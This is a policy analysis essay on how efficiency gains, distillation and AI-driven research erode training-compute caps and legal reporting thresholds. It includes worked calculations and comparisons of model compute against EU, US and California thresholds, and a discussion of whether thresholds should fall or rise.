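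Distillation, or copying from stronger models, could explain most of the Chinese companies' success, even if they have no unusual talent for doing research with little compute. Their success therefore doesn't necessarily show that limited compute does little to slow research. As a rough calculation, if leading companies' training compute grows fourfold a year and their methods become three times as efficient each year, their effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A company with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would then be about 11 months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the lag would fall to about six months.

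Epoch AI sees few signs that a shortage of compute makes companies more inventive overall. DeepSeek has produced notable innovations, and companies with little compute have a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But OpenAI and Google, which had plenty, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Smaller laboratories can imitate such breakthroughs quickly, and several had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

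Events in late 2026 show how much the Chinese companies relied on outside help. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres. People familiar with the plans of Moonshot, another Chinese company, said that losing this access completely could extend its usual six months between major releases to a year or more. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

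The companies could rent chips abroad, so they were never as short of compute as the export controls were meant to make them. They could also make up for chips they lacked by distilling their competitors' models, which is why Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes distillation as a threat to the controls. Their compute kept growing too. Under a cap that everyone observed, however, no one would have newer and larger models to copy, and the largest permitted run would stay the same size.

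If the restrictions hold, they may eventually provide a cleaner test. Z.AI's response so far fits Barnett's prediction that scarcity redirects research. While its larger model was delayed, it brought out GLM-5.4, which extends an existing 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm similar claims, that would be evidence that limiting compute pushes researchers towards efficiency gains that weaken a cap.

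### Research by AI systems

AI systems now do some of the research that makes training more efficient. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It can't be converted into a rate of progress, because Claude could lead 26% of the work without speeding it up by 26%.

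For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

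Even the lower figure would matter for a cap. Suppose again that effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, fourfold from training compute and threefold from efficiency. If training compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have to improve about 8-fold a year for overall progress to be 1.4 times as fast, and 36-fold for it to be twice as fast. A margin of 100 would last 2.2 years in the first case and 1.3 years in the second, compared with 4.2 years at the old rate. This conversion is crude, because METR measured improvement on tasks with clear answers and did not measure training efficiency separately.

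A training-compute cap would not undo this speed-up. Companies could keep using their existing models, because running them doesn't count towards the cap. At most, the cap would slow the development of models that are better at research.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2025 about whether such researchers could accelerate their own progress with a fixed supply of chips. The argument for acceleration is that better methods produce better or more numerous AI researchers, who then find still better methods. Epoch AI explains that the outcome depends on r, where each doubling of the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

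Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that efficiency has improved threefold a year, so assuming tenfold instead would raise them. But they also include gains that may have come from larger training runs rather than research. Forethought calculates that if progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, r should be halved, which could prevent the acceleration. An estimate of 1.5, for example, would become 0.75.

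Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the whole debate rests on weak data and needs experiments, according to a summary of their article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In July 2026, Phil Trammell raised another possible limit, which is that millions of AI researchers may be unable to divide up a problem and combine their results efficiently, however many chips they have. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year, but that finding applies to a company whose compute is still growing.

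Training data may be easier to improve than algorithms, because AI researchers could do it without any large training runs. Epoch AI considers this one way around a shortage of compute. Forethought expects it to become harder once the data is as good as the best human experts can provide, because AI systems would then have to create better examples themselves by thinking for a long time. That uses compute for running models rather than training them, so a cap limits it only if the rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

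For a government, the dispute matters most for limits on total compute. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and only compute limits the pace. In that scenario, a limit on a company's total chips would directly restrict its research, while a cap on single training runs would not restrict the AI systems doing the research.

### Restricting the research itself

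If limits on compute do little to slow research, governments could restrict the research directly, as MIRI's draft agreement would do for methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training. The strongest argument for doing so comes from the formula for a cap's lifetime. With a margin of 100 and efficiency tripling each year, a cap lasts 4.2 years. Halving the speed of research would extend that to 8.4 years. Without slowing research, governments would have to set the cap 100 times lower to get the same extension.

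A restriction could be useful even if some people broke it, because developers depend heavily on one another's published work. Barnett's list includes 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which came from DeepSeek. Since developers tend to cite their own research, the true share from outside DeepSeek is probably higher. A laboratory that had to work in secret could not publish its results, recruit openly or benefit from a large community making similar discoveries.

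The main drawback of such restrictions is that efficient training methods are useful to everyone, including universities and companies whose models pose little danger. Barnett acknowledges that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, and considers some delay worthwhile. The restrictions could also obstruct safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, makes models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, but it also makes them more useful, so a broad ban on new post-training methods might prevent improvements in safety as well as usefulness.

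Drawing the boundary would be difficult. The 36 innovations on Barnett's list came from seven countries, and academic groups produced seven of them. The list includes a way of splitting words into pieces, developed for machine translation in 2015, and a technique for programming graphics chips from 2014, three years before the Transformer. A law would have to cover much of computer science to avoid missing important discoveries like these. Regulators could also fail to recognize an innovation because, as Gundlach and colleagues describe, it may look unimportant in the small experiments where it first appears.

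Checking compliance would be harder still. Inspectors can look for the large clusters that some systems research requires, but an experiment on the scale of the original Transformer paper would be almost undetectable. To find experiments that small, they would have to rely on interviews, laboratory records and employees willing to report violations. Companies would resist access because inspectors would need to see the methods that companies most want to keep secret. Even in the voluntary assessment at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An international inspector could also spread the knowledge that the agreement was supposed to contain.

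A laboratory that uses AI systems to do its research needs fewer people, so fewer employees might report it. It also needs more chips to run those systems, which makes a large secret effort easier to find. To detect such efforts through their chip use, governments would have to monitor how companies use chips for inference as well as for training.

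## What existing legal thresholds now catch and miss

No existing law caps training compute, but governments have written several reporting thresholds since 2023, and these show how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Models near the thresholds have changed a great deal, while the EU's has stayed at 10^25 FLOP and the US executive order's at 10^26 FLOP, a figure California later adopted in SB 53.

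These thresholds are an imperfect guide to how well a cap would limit capability over time. Developers may legally cross a reporting threshold, so few have had much reason to train just below one. The EU also had little means of enforcing its duties until 2 August 2026, when, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers took effect. The evidence can therefore show only how capable models below a threshold became while larger runs were legal. If larger runs were illegal, developers might try harder to be efficient, but they would also lack the new and larger models that today's small models often learn from.

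### Models above the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that four models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, the year EU legislators agreed on the AI Act. The 2023 entries in Epoch AI's list of such models are GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection's Inflection-2. At that point, the threshold identified the frontier models fairly well.

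By mid-2025 the list had grown to 33 models, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. The developers now included the French company Mistral, China's Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Three later models with published estimates, xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, bring the total to at least 36.

No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also be above 10^26, based on a speculative 2025 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. So only three or four known models were above 10^26 when California passed SB 53 in September 2025.

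Outsiders have to estimate most of these figures, and the errors can be large enough to move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI first put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold, and later raised the figure sixfold. When a company reveals too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, whose compute the method overestimated almost fivefold. The method also put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the wrong side of the EU threshold, estimating 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the model took only about 8 × 10^24. Efficiency gains weaken the link between performance and compute that the method depends on, so a regulator can't tell from a model's performance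 alone whether its developer crossed a threshold.

### Stronger models below the EU line

GPT-4 makes a good reference point, because it was one of the few models above the EU line when legislators chose it. It also led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score much like the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, for about a year, longer than any model since. All the later models in this table except GPT-5 used less than 10^25 FLOP:

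| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 124.5 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
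| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

Phi-4 outscores GPT-4 with less than a twentieth of the compute, and would have been legal even under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. The strongest case from 2026 is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and performs about as well with about a seventh of the compute, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

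DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the model's total under EU rules could well exceed the threshold. Kimi K2.5 is further below it and scores only slightly lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The EU threshold no longer sorts models by capability. Mistral Large, a model from February 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 120.9, below every model in the table. Its compute is high enough that the law would presume it poses systemic risk, but the presumption would not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used 12% less compute and scores almost 29 points higher.

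Many of the models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold are also easier to spread. Epoch AI finds that openly available models that run on a personal computer match frontier capabilities less than a year after those capabilities first appear. Training models that small normally takes far less than 10^25 FLOP.

### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, worked through

How fast did efficiency have to improve for DeepSeek-R1 to be possible? OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 1.86 years later. The simplest calculation uses only the compute:

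(2.1 × 10^25) / (3.5 × 10^24) = 6

6^(1/1.86) ≈ 2.6

This gives a 2.6-fold fall a year, which is too low because it ignores how much better R1 is than GPT-4. R1 scores 13.9 points higher, and the calculation has to include the compute needed to gain those points without better methods.

As Ho and colleagues did, one can estimate that cost from a single family of models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The smallest took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 115.1, while the largest took 3.8 × 10^25 and scores 129.0. So Meta needed about 32 times the compute to gain 13.9 points, which happens to be exactly the gap between GPT-4 and R1. The full efficiency gain is then

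6 × 32 ≈ 190

190^(1/1.86) ≈ 17

or 17-fold a year. The older Llama 2 family gained points more cheaply. By its rate, 13.9 points cost slightly less than an 8-fold increase in compute, and the yearly efficiency gain comes to about 8-fold.

The lower figure may be safer, because Ho and colleagues thought the Llama 3.1 family's returns to compute looked suspiciously low. But the Llama 2 models were much smaller than GPT-4 or R1, so their rate may not apply at this scale.

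DeepSeek-V2 provides a check that hardly depends on this correction. Fourteen months after GPT-4, it nearly matched GPT-4's score with one twenty-first of the compute. That implies the compute needed fell 14-fold a year, or about 11-fold after allowing for DeepSeek-V2's slightly lower score. The DeepSeek-V2 and R1 comparisons both fit Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year for catch-up progress. But both involve an unusually efficient company, and part of R1's score also comes from long reasoning when it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

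Correcting for capability matters more for later models because developers mostly used efficiency gains to build stronger models, rather than to match GPT-4 with less compute. Measured by compute alone, the efficiency gain since GPT-4 appears to be only 1.8-fold a year for gpt-oss-120b and 1.3-fold for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which overstates how much progress slowed. A regulator who watched only the compute of new models would miss the improvement in capability.

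The EU threshold also allows a rough test of the formula for a cap's lifetime. GPT-4 used 2.1 times the threshold, so a cap set there to prevent GPT-4's capability would have had a margin of 2.1. By the formula, that cap would last eight months from GPT-4's release if efficiency triples each year, or four months if it rises tenfold. DeepSeek-V2, among the first models below the threshold to reach roughly GPT-4's level, came out 14 months after GPT-4. But it needed only a tenth of the compute the threshold allows, so a regulator could have seen the cap appear to hold for a year before a model far below it reached roughly the capability it was meant to prevent.

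### Why more models cross a fixed line each year

The number of models above the thresholds keeps growing, even as efficient models accumulate below them. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips for the largest run has grown about threefold a year. The rest of the growth in compute came from cheaper computation and longer runs.

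Training compute at the frontier is growing fivefold a year, which is tenfold every 17 months. The EU threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute but is a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Developers well behind the leaders can now afford to cross it.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, only 11 models exceeded the older threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but at least 324 probably did by May 2025.

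Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each legal line. They first projected all the compute that companies use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for about 90% of the total. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times gave these cumulative counts, with 90% intervals in brackets:

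| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

In the same simulation, the median number of new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028. The counts in the table therefore rise mainly because the largest runs grow while the thresholds stay fixed, and less because more models are trained near the frontier.

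The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable so far. The count of 36 models with published estimates or strong signs of large-scale training is within the forecast's interval for the end of 2025. The true number is probably closer to the median of 45, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for several flagship models from late 2025.

Three or four models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, which is at the bottom of the interval. Epoch AI's own forecast was slightly higher, at about 10 models by the start of 2026 and 30 (range 10 to 80) by the start of 2027. Nobody outside the companies can properly check the 2026 figures because so few developers disclose their training compute. But Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to expect a count near the lower end.

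None of these counts equals the number of models that a law covers. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and it is unclear whether its rules cover video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which Epoch AI includes. The counts could also be too low, because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are somewhat low because they are based on a database of notable models.

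A fixed threshold thus comes to cover too many models while still missing capable ones below it. Dean Ball, a longstanding sceptic of compute thresholds, described the resulting dilemma in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, so regulators will want to raise it. But better methods also give small models the capabilities of today's large ones, and a higher threshold would miss those small models even more often.

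Ball supported the second point by claiming that models with 8 billion parameters had matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. That is too strong a claim about general capability, because the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 still scores almost 11 points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. But the argument still holds, because Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, overtook GPT-4 only a few months after Ball's deadline.

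The growing number of models above the EU threshold is a problem if legislators wanted to supervise only a few leading companies, because the threshold now covers too many. If they thought that any model as capable as GPT-4 needed testing, the growth only means more work for the regulator. In that case, though, it is especially a problem that some models this capable fall below the threshold.

### GPT-5 and the flagships after it

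A more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one, even within the same company. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-5, released that August, took about a sixth of that but scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. If these estimates are right, GPT-4.5 is above California's compute threshold but GPT-5 is below it.

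This broke a long pattern in which each main GPT version used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. A GPT-5 that followed the trend would have used about 10^27 FLOP in pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Reasoning training then brought a roughly 10-fold saving, which made extra post-training far more attractive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

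OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable training data. Post-training involves a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as a disaster.

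GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A threshold that counts only the compute used to train the final model would miss most of this research compute.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Grok 4 is an extreme example of a large run with modest returns. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within half a point of it with less than a hundredth of its estimated compute. Some of that difference reflects xAI's inefficient methods, but the 10^26 FLOP threshold still catches Grok 4 and misses DeepSeek-V3.2.

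Epoch AI expected the trend to reverse. Developers had been scaling up post-training so quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon account for a large share of total training compute. Further growth would then require larger training runs, and GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's mid-2026 data can't show whether the trend has reversed, because they lack compute estimates for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Anthropic's flagships from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Those models include the highest-scoring ones in the index, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0.

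McCandlish's statement is the best evidence about this group, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used to train its models. The statement suggests that a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026, three years after the US government chose that number as its reporting threshold. He did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell which of Anthropic's flagships are above California's threshold.

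## Whether a threshold must fall over time

Whether governments should lower or raise a threshold in response to efficiency gains depends on its purpose. If they want to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, they eventually have to lower it, unless progress stops or the danger passes first. If they want to find out early what the newest models can do, they may have to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing.

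### The case for a falling cap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made an early call for a falling cap in a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to limit the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The limit would apply without exception, even to governments and militaries.

A draft treaty from the same year would set a global compute cap, prohibiting AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. Its drafters expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time, so the treaty would require member states to review the cap at least once a year, but it does not specify how fast the cap should fall. A new international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

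Both proposals are based on the reasoning that a fixed cap becomes weaker as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, leaving the cap alone has the same effect as tripling it every year while methods stay the same. Few governments that had just agreed on a cap would vote to raise it that quickly.

The case for lowering a threshold over time is strongest if the danger is a model that nobody can control, because one such model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A responsible company may recognise the danger and hold back, but Pilz and colleagues point out that efficiency gains would keep spreading the ability to build such a model, which makes it much more likely that someone eventually does.

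MIRI's draft agreement lets the parties change its thresholds but sets no schedule for doing so. It relies on a low starting point and on keeping new methods out of large training runs. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also thinks the frontier may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI has announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect only after a year or two. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then be equivalent to a run three to nine times larger at the time MIRI chose the number.

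Inspectors would probably check that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If this worked, efficiency in that range would not improve and the cap would not need to fall. But nobody would monitor smaller runs, so MIRI is also gambling that 10^22 FLOP won't be enough for a superintelligence even with illicit new methods. If illicit research tripled efficiency each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a pre-agreement run of 10^24 after 4.2 years. The ban on research should slow these gains. However, inspectors may find a better dataset harder to recognise than a new algorithm, and much of the recent progress probably came from data.

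MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, which it hopes is well beyond today's best models. Someone worried mainly about job losses might want no model ever to surpass the existing ones. The margin would then be much smaller, so governments would have to start lowering the cap sooner.

### A wide margin and no schedule

Governments could also set the cap very low and leave it there. They would then not have to renegotiate it every year or agree on a rate of decline.

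Nobody knows how much compute the forbidden capability needs, but suppose it is 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. A cap of 10^24 FLOP has a margin of 1,000. By the lifetime formula, the cap lasts 6.3 years if efficiency triples each year. It lasts 17 years if efficiency grows 1.5-fold each year, which is the lower end of the plausible range for a capability that no model has yet.

In the meantime, people do without the useful AI that the fixed cap rules out. At first, the largest permitted run has a thousandth of the compute that the dangerous one needs. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a thousandfold difference in compute is worth about 1.2 units (0.168 × ln 1,000), slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A cap that started just below the danger level and fell from there would have allowed models better by almost that amount. This difference shrinks as methods improve,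 falling to half its initial size midway through the period in which the fixed cap works and to zero when the cap stops working.

MIRI doesn't estimate how much this loss would matter. The loss would be smaller if people could keep using models trained before the agreement, because they would give up only future improvements.

A wide margin has the advantage that it still helps if governments have misjudged the rate of progress. This table compares three policies, assuming that inspectors can enforce even a very low cap:

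| Policy | Efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1,000, cap never lowered | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| Margin of 10, cap lowered 3-fold a year | No expiry, but stricter every year | No expiry | 1.9 years |
| Margin of 1,000, cap lowered 3-fold a year | No expiry, but stricter every year | No expiry | 5.7 years |

If efficiency improves much faster than expected, the fixed cap with the wide margin outlasts the falling cap with the narrow one. A government that needs a cap for only a few years, until researchers have better methods for controlling AI, could reasonably choose a cap with a wide margin and no schedule for lowering it. If it can't say when the need will end, it also has to plan to lower the cap, since even a very wide margin eventually runs out.

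### Reasons to hold or raise a reporting threshold

Heim and Koessler write that a regulator can set a reporting threshold above the largest existing training runs, at about their level, or below them. A threshold above them covers only models that may have unprecedented capabilities. One below them provides a margin of safety but covers many models that turn out to be harmless.

The first two kinds have to move as the frontier moves. The EU AI Act's threshold is of the second kind, because the Act defines the capabilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret "the most advanced models" as a group that changes over time, so the EU would have to raise its threshold as frontier models use more compute. Raising it works only while the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. A threshold that followed the largest training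 runs could have missed GPT-5, which took far less compute than GPT-4.5.

A regulator may instead want the threshold to correspond to a fixed level of risk. Efficiency gains are then a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler argue that these gains set only an upper limit on how fast it may need to fall. The same capability can become less risky if AI helps defenders more than attackers, if fewer people want to misuse it, or if institutions learn to cope. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends deliberate efforts to help institutions cope, which reduce the expected harm from a capability that has already spread.

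Suppose efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, while better defences let society tolerate models with *a* times as much effective compute each year. The threshold should then be multiplied by *a*/*g* annually. With *g* = 3 and *a* = 2, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 4.4 × 10^24 after two years, compared with 1.1 × 10^24 if defences had not improved. If *a* is larger than *g*, the threshold should rise.

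By the same formula, the threshold has to fall faster than efficiency improves if a is less than 1. This happens if AI helps attackers more than defenders, or if models prove riskier than regulators thought.

Heim and Koessler expect thresholds to rise as knowledge improves. Regulators cover many models because they might be dangerous, and each model that turns out to be harmless is a reason to raise the threshold. The evidence since 2024 has been less reassuring than this suggests, as AI companies' statements about biological and chemical weapons show.

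Heim and Koessler's remaining reason for raising a threshold is the burden on small developers. As chips get cheaper, more start-ups and universities can afford a training run above the threshold, and the regulator has more models to oversee. Raising the threshold exempts these developers, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that society then accepts more risk. They also criticise the EU AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to update its threshold, since cheaper chips do not make the resulting model more capable.

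### The regulator's dilemma

Heim and Koessler credit Winter and Bullock with observing that efficiency gains may put regulators in a dilemma. Better methods make models trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also let more developers build capable models, so the threshold may burden many small organisations, which is a reason to raise it.

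The second half of the dilemma does not follow from better algorithms alone, because they don't make 10^25 operations cheaper and so don't push a small firm over a fixed threshold. The firm comes under the rule if the regulator lowers the threshold, or if larger runs become affordable for some other reason. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an Institute for Law & AI article about rules that rely on imperfect proxies, separates the effects of cheaper compute from those of better algorithms, as Dean Ball did.

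The regulatory burden would grow quickly if a regulator lowered its threshold to keep up with efficiency gains. If the EU had lowered its threshold of 10^25 FLOP 3-fold a year from 2024, the cost of a training run at the threshold would have fallen 3.9-fold a year, because compute per dollar also improves about 1.3-fold a year. That cost would have dropped from about $7 million in 2024 to about $120,000 by 2027, which many universities and start-ups could afford. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, projected a similar fall in the cost of reaching a given capability, about 1,000-fold in five years.

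The US government faced part of this problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers. In 1991 the limit was 195 million theoretical operations per second. As foreign manufacturers began to sell faster machines, the government raised the limit in six steps to 85 billion in 2000, a 436-fold increase in nine years. By then, buyers could also link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The limit had lost its purpose, but the government kept controls of this type until 2006.

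Raising the limit made sense in that case because an export ban achieves little once the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. That reasoning does not apply to a cap on dangerous training runs, which do not become safer when more people can afford them.

The dilemma is less severe for a reporting threshold if the duties are light. A regulator could require a short notification above a low threshold and expensive tests only above a higher one. The dilemma is worse for a licensing system such as the one in *Certified Safe* (2024), which is modeled on the approval of new aircraft. Developers would need permission before starting a training run above a large threshold, and would later have to prove that the model met a list of safety requirements. Lowering that threshold could impose a process designed for the richest companies on small ones. One of the five main challenges the proposal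 lists is that a compute threshold may not be adequate for filtering out safe models.

### The argument from warning time

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* supports a threshold that slowly rises, so that only a few of the largest developers have to test their models. Such a threshold is suited to detecting a dangerous capability when it first appears. It would miss smaller models that later reproduce the capability, and the article leaves open whether regulators should eventually lower the threshold to catch them.

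A threshold may not need to fall if society can prepare for dangerous capabilities before they become cheap to develop. The largest developers usually reach these capabilities first, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require them to share what they find, so that society can strengthen its defences in time.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner contrasts policies aimed at the frontier with policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few very large projects, but to keep a fixed capability away from terrorists, it has to watch smaller and smaller ones. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. Controls would become more invasive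 and less effective every year. Toner would therefore delay the spread of a capability only for a limited time and use that interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences. Her argument is a serious objection to lowering any threshold indefinitely.

For cyberattacks, the buffer now seems to be about half a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. These figures measure how soon people can download a capability. Training it from scratch may take longer, but an attacker who can download a model doesn't need to train one.

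Early access to an AI model can help well-resourced defenders find many more software flaws. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large US technology firms early use of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model for finding such flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. The study is therefore better evidence that defenders found more flaws safely than that attacks became rarer.

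Other defenders have had more trouble. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 that strained emergency response teams, though Lambert takes the response as a sign that the system is working. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had already concluded from a June warning by the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that governments could no longer reserve powerful hacking capabilities for well-meaning users.

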